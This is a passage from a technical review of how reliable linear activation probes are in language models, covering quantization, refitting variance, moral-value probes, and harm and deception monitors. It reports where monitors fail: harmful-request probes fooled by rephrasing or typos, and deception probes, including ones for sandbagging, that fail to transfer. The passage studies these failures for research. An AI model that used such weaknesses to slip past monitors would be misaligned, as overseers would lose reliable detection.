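*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the most direct test of how quantization affects probes. Duan trained linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to quantized versions of those models. Across 840 combinations of probe, layer, training sample and quantization method, the median drop in AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantization. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of cases, and never fell below 0.70, the minimum Duan set for a usable probe.

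*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization did not affect the AUROC of lie detectors on larger models (Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters). Together with Duan's results, this is good evidence that probes still rank texts well after quantization. Neither study reports how many individual classifications changed at a fixed threshold.

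Research on voice recognition suggests that such flips would occur mainly near the decision threshold. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) examined a system that decides whether two recordings come from the same person. With weights stored in only 2 bits, 24 percent of decisions within 0.01 of the threshold changed for the worse, compared with 0.016 percent of those more than 0.1 away.

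### What this means for value probes

Nobody appears to have published a similar count of flipped verdicts for value probes. Khatri's tasks were probably easier than detecting most values. At the prompt, the logistic regressions classified about 86 percent of film reviews and 98 percent of text messages correctly, so most scores were probably well away from the threshold. The moral directions that Yu and colleagues tested on Reddit posts typically had an AUROC of around 0.6, so the scores of positive and negative examples overlap heavily.

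The formula for the flip rate gives a rough upper estimate for such a probe. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at its peak, where a range one standard deviation wide contains about 40 percent of texts. If noise moves the scores by an average of 1 to 2 percent of a standard deviation, about 0.4 to 0.8 percent of verdicts would flip. This is several times the rate that Khatri found at the prompt, but numerical noise would still be a minor source of error, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would misjudge roughly four in ten texts anyway.

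Flips matter more when a probe flags only a few texts. If the threshold flags the top 1 percent of the same bell curve, noise averaging 1 percent of a standard deviation would flip only about 0.03 percent of all verdicts. But about half of those flips would remove a flag, so roughly one in 75 flagged texts would lose their flag in another run.

Khatri's setup was also narrower than everyday use in several ways:

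- The batches contained at most 16 texts, while busy servers often process many more at once.
- The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none was a mixture-of-experts model, where rounding can matter more.
- The software stayed the same throughout. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that major updates to kernel libraries changed activations by 1 to 5 percent, which is as much as or more than a new batch size did in Khatri's test.
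- The counts of individual flips cover only probes trained on float32 activations from the final layer.
- Khatri trained each probe with a single random seed, so the study can't show whether changing the batch size matters more or less than training the probe again.

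## Whether a rebuilt probe gives the same answers

Khatri trained each probe once and kept its weights fixed while the activations changed. Someone who rebuilds a probe has to train it again and may get different weights, even if the activations are bit-for-bit identical.

### When the fitting problem has one solution

Logistic regression with the penalty α‖w‖² has exactly one best set of weights for a given set of examples. Because its loss is shaped like a bowl, any correct program that runs long enough reaches those weights, whatever weights it starts from. Ridge regression also has a single solution, and the difference of means is calculated directly from a formula.

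Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum. Suppose the training set has two texts, a positive one with the activation (1, 0) and a negative one with (−1, 0). The weights (1, 0) classify both correctly with an average loss of 0.31. The weights (2, 0) lower the loss to 0.13, and (10, 0) lower it to 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero, so the final weights depend on when training stops. The same happens whenever the examples are separable, meaning that some probe scores every positive example above zero and every negative one below.

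A linear probe can almost always separate 64 labeled examples in 2,048 dimensions. Giving each example a chosen score means solving 64 equations of the form w·h + b = target, and the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers. Unless some of the activations are redundant, a solution exists for any targets, even random labels. (Similarly, a straight line can separate any three points on a page, whatever their labels, if the points don't all lie on one line.) Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe found a concept. The equations also leave 1,985 degrees of freedom, so infinitely many probes agree on every training text but disagree about other texts.

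The training procedure then decides which of these probes comes out. Plain gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, which for w is

Σ (σ(w·h + b) − y) h

Each example adds a multiple of its own activation to the update, so every update is a weighted sum of the 64 activations. Any part of w at right angles to all of them keeps its starting value. In the example with two texts, suppose one person starts from the weights (0, 0.5) and another from (0, −0.5), and both train until the first weight is 1. Their probes, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), give identical scores on the training texts, but a new text with the activation (0.3, 1) scores 0.8 on the first probe and −0.2 on the second.

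Starting from zero avoids this problem, and so does an L2 penalty, which shrinks the unused part of w towards zero. The rest of w keeps growing during training, so the unused part would eventually become negligible by comparison, but this would take very long because the growth is extremely slow.

Unlike plain gradient descent, the popular variant Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the gradient is (2, 1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1), which has a component at right angles to (2, 1). That component can change scores on new texts without changing any score on the training texts. So anyone who wants to reproduce the direction of an unpenalised logistic regression probe needs to know the optimiser, the step size, the number of steps and the starting weights.

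### What happens when the reference examples change

Even when a probe has a unique solution for a given set of examples, changing the examples changes the solution. Wenkmann and Garreau analysed this for Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. Two users with the same concept examples, such as striped pictures, will usually draw different random pictures as reference examples, and so get different directions.

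Their main theorem covers logistic regression with an L2 penalty. If w_N is the weight vector fitted with N random reference examples, and w_∞ is the vector it approaches as N grows, then

√N (w_N − w_∞) → Normal(0, V)

When N is large, the fitted weights approximately follow a normal distribution around w_∞, with a shape described by V and a width that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The total variance across all the weights shrinks as 1/N, so using ten times as many reference examples cuts it to a tenth and the typical distance from w_∞ to about a third. The theorem assumes that the limit w_∞ exists and that the random examples surround the average concept example on all sides. Wenkmann and Garreau checked such assumptions on their data but did not derive them.

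For the difference of means, the result is simpler and holds for every N, not just large ones. The average of N independent activations has exactly 1/N the variance of one activation, and the average of the concept examples has no variance because those examples are fixed.

The experiments used 10 to 300 reference examples (N), and the variance followed the 1/N rule more closely for the difference of means than for logistic regression. One test used a BERT model that classifies film reviews, with hand-picked adjectives as the concept examples. In an early layer, the fitted curve for the variance was 4.02/N + 0.121 for logistic regression and almost exactly 2.42/N for the difference of means. According to these curves, going from 10 to 300 examples divides the variance by about 4 for logistic regression and by 30 for the difference of means. The theorem concerns very large N, so 300 examples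 may be too few for it to apply to logistic regression. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means because it gives more stable directions and takes much less time to compute.

They also varied how they fitted the probe, using a small network that predicts incomes. Changing the starting weights made almost no difference to the variability, as one would expect with a penalty. A stronger penalty reduced the variability, because a very strong penalty keeps w close to zero, where the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference of means. Strongly penalised logistic regression therefore approaches the difference-of-means method, which is steadier.

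The theorem says nothing about the choice of concept examples, which it holds fixed. Another team that collects its own striped pictures will approach a different w_∞, however many reference examples it uses. For the difference of means, it is easy to add this second source of variation. With M randomly chosen concept examples, the total variance is

(variance of a concept activation)/M + (variance of a reference activation)/N

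If both variances are 1 and M is 50, raising N from 50 to 1,000 lowers the total only from 0.040 to 0.021, and no number of reference examples can bring it below 0.020. In further experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied M, and larger concept sets made the directions steadier for images, tables and text. A researcher building a value probe often has a few dozen examples of fairness and unlimited neutral text, so writing more fairness examples is likely to help more than adding neutral text.

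### Why a count can stay unstable when the direction settles

Concept activation vectors are usually used to compute a TCAV score. For zebras and stripes, this is the share of zebra pictures for which a small move along the stripes direction would raise the network's zebra score. A TCAV score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether stripes matter.

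Adding more reference examples does not reliably make the TCAV score more stable. In many of their experiments, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off, although the direction itself kept getting steadier. Their explanation is that some pictures are borderline, meaning that the effect of the concept (stripes, for example) on them is exactly zero in the limit. The sign of the effect in any one run is then random, no matter how little the direction varies. Borderline pictures also tend to change sign together, since they all depend on the same direction. If 10 out of 100 pictures are borderline and all of them change sign, the score jumps by 0.1. When the effect is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign does eventually settle, but only once the remaining variation is smaller than the effect's distance from zero.

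The same applies to any count or share of classifications, such as the share of a company's emails that a fairness probe labels fair. If many emails score near the threshold, rebuilding the probe can change that share noticeably even when the new direction is very close to the old one.

If s runs use independent reference examples, the variance of their average score is 1/s of the variance of a single run, so averaging 16 runs reduces the typical deviation to a quarter. A user with 2,000 reference examples should split them into, say, 20 runs of 100 to get a stable TCAV score, or put them all into one fit to get a stable direction. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between runs. All 20 runs use the same concept examples, so an unrepresentative set of striped pictures affects the average as much as it affects each run.

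### Six moral probes and their resampled copies

Reblitz-Richardson (August 2026) tested the stability of value directions in OLMo-2 1B, with one probe per layer for each of the six moral foundations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentence pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation had 32 pairs for training and 8 for testing. Training used Adam for 50 passes through the data, with no penalty and no fixed random seed, so the fitting problem had no single solution.

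Accuracy on the test sentences reached 100 percent for every foundation in at least one layer, and the lowest result in any layer was 87.5 percent. But each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent.

Reblitz-Richardson used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to see how much the directions depended on the particular sentences. The method draws 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. A new probe is then trained on this sample, and the cosine between its direction and the original one measures how similar they are. Reblitz-Richardson repeated this 200 times for every foundation and layer.

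In the first three layers, the average cosine was between 0.74 and 0.80. It rose to between 0.80 and 0.85 from layer 6 onwards (counting from 0), except for authority in layer 8, where it was 0.79. Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the probes clearly found something in common. Still, a cosine of 0.8 means the directions are 37 degrees apart. Reblitz-Richardson counts directions above 0.8 as stable, but this threshold is a convention. For a related set of probes, trained on moral dilemmas with only 16 pairs each, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 directions passed.

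Using a larger model did not make the probes more stable. In OLMo-2 7B, 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer were above 0.8, and the rest were between 0.72 and 0.80. Fairness was the least stable foundation, with only 7 of 32 layers above 0.8.

The bootstrap is also an easy test, because each sample contains only pairs that the original probe was built from, about 20 different ones on average. If two resampled directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original and deviate from it independently, their cosine with each other is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A probe built from 32 new pairs would share no sentences with the original, so its direction should differ more than the resampled ones do.

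Reblitz-Richardson made one such comparison, computing directions for OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short moral scenarios published earlier by psychologists, with five scenarios per foundation. Using the difference of means for both datasets, the cosines between these directions and those from the sentence pairs ranged from 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). Five scenarios are very few, so much of the disagreement may be sampling noise. Even so, Reblitz-Richardson is generous in treating any agreement as evidence of real moral representations. All the moral directions overlap to some extent, so the fairness directions from two datasets could have a cosine of 0.14 because both respond to moral content in general.

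The fitting method mattered about as much as the choice of sentences. On identical data, the logistic regression and difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.72. Reblitz-Richardson also tried subtracting each neutral activation from its paired moral activation and taking the direction in which these differences vary most. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.26 with the logistic regression directions, and their accuracy was poor.

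### A pattern that came from the random numbers

The study also tracked the six directions across 37 saved copies of OLMo-2 1B from early in its training. For each copy, it measured how much the foundations overlap by averaging the cosines between the directions of different foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson ran an early version of this analysis in several batches without a fixed seed. The average cosine appeared to jump between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at every multiple of 5,000 training steps. These jumps, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that models learn morality in stages, disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with a fixed seed. The average cosine then rose smoothly from 0.06 to 0.34 in the first 5,000 steps and declined slowly to 0.29.

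The accuracy curve was the same in both versions, so checking accuracy could not have revealed the mistake. Fixing the seed made the comparison between copies fair, but the directions are no more certain, because a fixed seed only repeats one draw of the random numbers. Running each fit with several seeds and reporting the spread would show how much the directions depend on the seed.

### How much of the overlap is moral?

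In the fully trained model, the six foundation directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with each other. This may be because all six respond to moral content, or because any probe that contrasts striking sentences with bland ones picks up the same general difference.

To decide between these, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes the same way, with 32 pairs each and matched partners, for non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These probes also reached 100 percent accuracy, but the average cosine between their directions was only 0.013. The overlap between the moral directions is about 20 times as large, so it does not come from the method alone.

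In a further control, the six non-moral probes all used one shared set of 40 neutral sentences instead of matched partners, and their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. A researcher who rebuilt the moral probes with a shared pool of neutral text might therefore find a large overlap between care and authority that comes mostly from the pool. The published description of a probe needs to include its negative examples, or at least exact instructions for making them.

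The study acknowledges that its control does not rule out emotion as an explanation for the overlap. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and six probes for different emotions might overlap just as much.

### Low cosines and similar scores

Other studies found both low and very high cosines. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten L2-penalised probes for toxic responses in Gemma-3-1B, each on its own set of 500 examples, and report low cosines between them. The penalty guarantees a unique solution only for a given dataset, so probes trained on different datasets can still differ. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) refitted a strongly penalised truth probe, using the same examples each time, on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. The new directions had a cosine of about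 0.97 with the original.

| What differed between the probes | Concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The model's fine-tuning, with the same examples | Truth | about 0.97 |
| Pairs resampled from one set | Moral foundations | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Fitting method, with the same examples | Moral foundations | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Independently written examples | Moral foundations | 0.07 to 0.21 |

The rows come from different models and methods, so their exact order means little. But together with the toxicity probes, they suggest that using new examples usually changes a direction more than any other change a careful rebuilder would make.

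A low cosine does not necessarily mean different verdicts, because the cosine gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that its data filled fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still score nearly every text alike. A better measure for this purpose is the Mahalanobis cosine,

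(u·Kv) / (√(u·Ku) √(v·Kv))

where u and v are the two weight vectors and K is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores over a set of texts.

The probes (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) from the beginning of this section have a plain cosine of 0.6. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 1 on familiar text and the second a variance of 0.01, the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.995, so the probes are practically interchangeable there. If the second number has a variance of 4 on new text and the first still has a variance of 1, the correlation is zero.

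In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the measure on 24 datasets. They took a probe trained on one dataset, measured its AUROC on a second, and compared the probe with one trained on the second dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained at least 93 percent of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6 percent. The Mahalanobis cosine explained less, 79 percent, when the comparison probe was a difference of means. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the same kind of cosine to compare five refits of a detector for artificial images.

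Two probes whose scores are highly correlated can still give different verdicts on some texts. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the thresholds are in the middle, the probes disagree on a share of texts equal to arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This share is about 3 percent for a correlation of 0.995, 14 percent for 0.9 and 20 percent for 0.8. It is smaller if the probe separates its classes well, since fewer texts are then near the threshold. Changing the batch size flipped about 0.14 percent of verdicts in Khatri's test, so rebuilding a probe is likely to change many more verdicts than numerical noise does. However, the tasks differ, and neither Wenkmann and Garreau nor Reblitz-Richardson counted such flips for value probes.

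### Filters, patterns and when the direction matters

More examples make a direction more stable, but different methods can still produce different directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) use two terms from brain imaging to distinguish these directions. A filter is a classifier's weight vector, which weights the numbers in an activation to tell the classes apart. A pattern describes how the activations change when the concept is present. One finds it by predicting each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is exactly the difference of means.

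Marks and Tegmark's explanation of why logistic regression tilts away from a concept's direction applies to filters in general. Pahde and colleagues add that filters depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying the same entry in every activation vector by ten also multiplies the pattern's matching entry by ten, but in an unpenalised logistic regression it divides the filter's matching weight by ten, so the scores stay the same. Many researchers rescale activations before fitting, as Wehner and Fritz did, so two teams can publish different weight vectors for effectively the same classifier. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation used in the rescaling converts it back to the original units.

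Pahde and colleagues compared both kinds of direction with a known answer. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 layers they examined in one type of network, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to this true change than the filter was. The filter was better at telling apart images with and without the concept. The comparison with the true change somewhat favours the pattern, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. But this difference is the relevant one for someone who wants to add or remove a concept.

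Pahde and colleagues tested the practical effect by trying to remove a concept from a network. The network had learned to use the timestamp as a clue for melanoma, and 62 percent of the evidence for its decisions came from the timestamp area. They retrained it to ignore a given direction. This share fell to 26 percent when the direction was the pattern, but only to between 54 and 60 percent when it was a filter. All of the filters came from standard classifiers that a user could have considered good enough.

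A company that uses a probe only to sort customer emails similar to the training texts can accept a different weight vector each time it retrains the probe, and may even prefer a filter. But the direction matters to a researcher who steers a model towards fairness, removes a concept from its activations, or concludes from the angle between two probes that a model treats loyalty and authority as similar. Besides high accuracy, that researcher has to show that the result holds with new examples and with another reasonable fitting method.

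## Whether a probe works on new text and other models

Two teams can independently train probes that have nearly the same direction and both misjudge text unlike the training data. Researchers usually test a probe on held-back texts from the same collection as the training texts. These share the training texts' topics, phrasing and format, so a probe that relies on any of these will pass. Changing the wording, the dataset or the model is a harder test, and how a probe fails can show what it learned. Apart from the tests on Reddit posts and concrete events described earlier, most of the evidence comes from probes for harmful requests and deception.

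### Harmful requests from unfamiliar collections

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang and colleagues tested probes on instruction-tuned Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven public collections of harmful requests and four of harmless ones. Their classifier read the activations of the last token at the last layer. It was a support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes.

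Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-back texts from the training collections. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, together with one harmful collection, and tested them on three collections not used in training. The table gives the accuracy in percent for two of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training texts | Training collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
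|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Each unfamiliar collection contains only one class, so a probe that labels everything harmless scores 100 percent on Dolly and 0 percent on HarmBench and AdvBench. Some of these probes came close to those scores, possibly because of phrasing. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions. Such a probe would label most of HarmBench and AdvBench harmless, because they mostly contain instructions.

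A new threshold would not have fixed the worst case. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10 percent of the harmless Dolly texts and none of the harmful HarmBench requests, so the flagged texts all scored higher than every harmful request.

To test the effect of phrasing directly, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each harmful request into a harmless one with the same grammar. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these requests as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the requests, that share rose to between 83 and 100 percent. Because the content was harmless both times, this is the paper's best evidence that the probes responded to phrasing.

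One weakness is that GPT-4o was instructed to pick replacements that look or sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Rephrasing probably removed some of this oddness along with the harmful style, so strange wording may explain part of the effect. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

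The researchers also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. It reached 84 to 100 percent on held-back texts from the training collections. The collections are therefore easy to tell apart by vocabulary, but the probes may not have used the same words.

The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was safe. Three models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of the requests in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.8 percent on AdvBench, where the better of its two probes got 41.7. The model can evidently recognise these requests as harmful, so a lack of understanding in the model does not explain the probes' failure. But Wang and colleagues asked the models only about ordinary requests, not the cleaned ones that were the probes' hardest test. *Faithful Latent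 Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) states its conclusion about such monitors in its title, which specifies that the comparison is at a matched false alarm rate.

### What better data and design can do

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. In support, they report similar failures at the first, middle and last layers, with logistic regression and a small neural network, and in base models. (They write that instruction tuning helped slightly on unfamiliar data, but their own figures show the base model ahead for Llama and Qwen.)

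None of these variations adds harmless requests phrased like harmful ones to the training set. If phrasing matches the label in every training example, nothing in the data teaches a classifier to ignore it. Jin and colleagues had the same problem with security and computer vocabulary, and reduced it by pairing their texts. The results are therefore strong evidence against a common way of training probes, but weaker evidence against probes in general.

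David, Fomin and LeVi (2026, *Latent Undertow*) trained a linear probe for malicious requests, again on Llama-3.1-8B, using 29 datasets with about 168,000 texts. They then added ordinary typing errors to the test texts, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages the probe caught fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent.

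Typos near the end of the user's message affected the probe most because it read the activation at the message's last token. A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect drops below 15 percent of its initial size within about ten tokens. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation the probe read by 26 degrees. For comparison, the activations for two unrelated messages are typically 35 degrees apart.

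Averaging over more tokens helps with errors near the end of a message but may not help with errors throughout it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of malicious messages caught.

| Probe | Errors mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |

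David and colleagues also added typing errors to the training texts, which reduced the loss for the last-token probe from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Moving the reading position worked better, leaving a loss of 0.6 points. For this, they had the model process a short fixed text after the user's message, on a separate branch that doesn't affect its reply, and they read the activation there.

Testing on an unfamiliar dataset lowered the probes' scores far more than typos did. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC of their five types of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 and accuracy to between 77 and 81 percent, even without typos. These scores are still much better than most of those in *False Sense of Security*, whose probes were each trained on only two datasets. More varied training data is the obvious possible explanation, but the experiments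 differ in too many ways to credit it alone.

A probe's usefulness also depends on what it is trained to detect. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction mainly made them refuse. A detector based on the harmfulness signal performed about as well as Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. A probe trained with refused requests as its examples of harm might pick up the refusal direction instead, and would then miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

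Whether probes work across languages is largely untested. Wang and colleagues used mainly English data, and they warn that harmful content can look different in other languages and cultures. This concern applies even more to values such as tradition or respect, which people express differently across cultures.

### Recomputing a result and replicating it

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that linear probes could distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999. In August 2026, an outside researcher recalculated nine of the published values from the scores Apollo Research had released, and all nine matched exactly.

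The match in this check confirms the arithmetic, because AUROC depends only on the scores and the labels. The check did not involve running a language model or training a probe, and the values would have matched even if the probe had only learned to recognise a format.

Rerunning the original code tests more of the work, including the extraction of activations and the training of probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rerunning its three notebooks reproduces every number except the scores given by a judge. For this, the researchers gave every random step its own seed. They also replaced a Python function whose results differ between sessions, because it would have changed which examples went into training. Khatri made a similar check in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, retraining all 864 probes on the stored activations,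 and got the same accuracy in all 7,776 evaluations. Exact agreement is expected when the data, code and seeds are fixed, so it rules out some mistakes but doesn't show that the finding holds elsewhere.

Replication requires new evidence, such as other texts or models. In the same re-examination, the researcher then applied the method to five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo Research's datasets. These cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). For each model, the researcher trained a logistic regression on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 transfer tests.

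On held-back examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfer tests, it averaged 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with values from 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise these values to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a user would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign was wrong.

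The difference in format may explain the reversal, since the role-playing data are free conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which suggests that some simple feature separates the classes there, but the test did not isolate this feature.

The re-examination does not refute the original finding. The five models read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, so their activations reflect how they process another model's deception. The data also included only 84 honest role-playing dialogues. In early trials with about 17 honest dialogues for validation, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, so the researcher switched to cross-validation, in which every dialogue serves as a test example once. The results do show that a probe can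 fail badly on another dataset with the same label, and that the original AUROC values do not reveal this risk, even if they can be recomputed exactly.

### Statements and their opposites

Negation is a difficult change of wording for a probe because one short word reverses the meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses negation to test unsupervised probes on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

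Their starting point is Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, and trains a linear probe with a sigmoid to minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the outputs for the "Yes" and "No" copies. The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, and the second rules out the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything.

Sadiekh and colleagues built two types of pairs, each with a harmful and a safe statement. In the first type, the statements express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In the second, one statement negates the other, as in "X is inferior" and "X is not inferior". The word "not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones, so its presence alone hardly helps predict the label.

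The study's contradiction index measures whether the probe treats opposite statements alike. It multiplies the "Yes" outputs for the safe and the harmful statement, multiplies the two "No" outputs, and adds the products. Suppose the safe statement gets 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", and the harmful one gets 0.2 and 0.8. The index is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If both statements get 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.82. The index is also low when most outputs are close to zero, so a low value doesn't prove understanding. The study therefore combines it with accuracy and a second measure of consistency.

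As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while switching between the two types of pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes therefore responded to the negation itself, not just to the words around it.

However, this analysis includes only layers where the probe was at least 62.5 percent accurate. Only about half of the layers in the larger models met that threshold, and 28 percent reached 75 percent accuracy. In the smaller models, less than 2 percent of layers did. The control is good evidence about layers where the probe works, but a probe at an arbitrary layer would often fail.

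The study also goes too far in describing high scores for harmful statements as belief in them. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same CCS loss as 0.1 and 0.9, so training cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Researchers need labelled examples to determine this before they can use the scores as evidence of what a model believes.

### Subtracting what a simpler explanation predicts

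A probe may succeed because its task is easy to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. The paper studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "run" might always count as an adjective and "the" as a verb. Knowing grammar doesn't help a probe predict these labels, so it can only learn them by memorising the label for each word.

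Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's label.

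High selectivity does not show that a probe detects the value it is named for. A "security" probe that detects mentions of police would have high selectivity, because mentions of police predict the real labels but not random ones. Shuffling all the labels, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, has the same limitation. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check and take a high score to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too generous for value probes.

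Current studies can do better by using a control that preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

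The same idea would work for topics in value probes. Suppose 80 of the 100 positive examples for security and 20 of the 100 negative ones are about computers, and the rest are about homes. Shuffling the labels within each topic leaves these counts unchanged. A probe that detects only the topic gets an AUROC of 0.80, because it ranks 64 percent of the positive-negative pairs correctly and ties on another 32 percent, which count half. If the real probe scores 0.85, it beats the topic-only probe by only 0.05.

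Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, subtracted a different signal, the model's confidence in its own output. The probes in this study, published in April 2026, estimate how badly the model will predict each next token. The highest probability that the model gives to any token already contains much of that information. Carmichael therefore calculated a partial correlation, which for a single control variable z is

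(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the correlation between the probe's score and the prediction error, and the other two are their correlations with confidence. If r_xy is 0.5 and the other two are −0.6, the result is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22.

In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, controlling for confidence reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44 percent. Controlling for activation length as well made no difference, but controlling for how widely the model spreads its probabilities lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation length removed an average of 60 percent of the correlation (range 44 to 76 percent).

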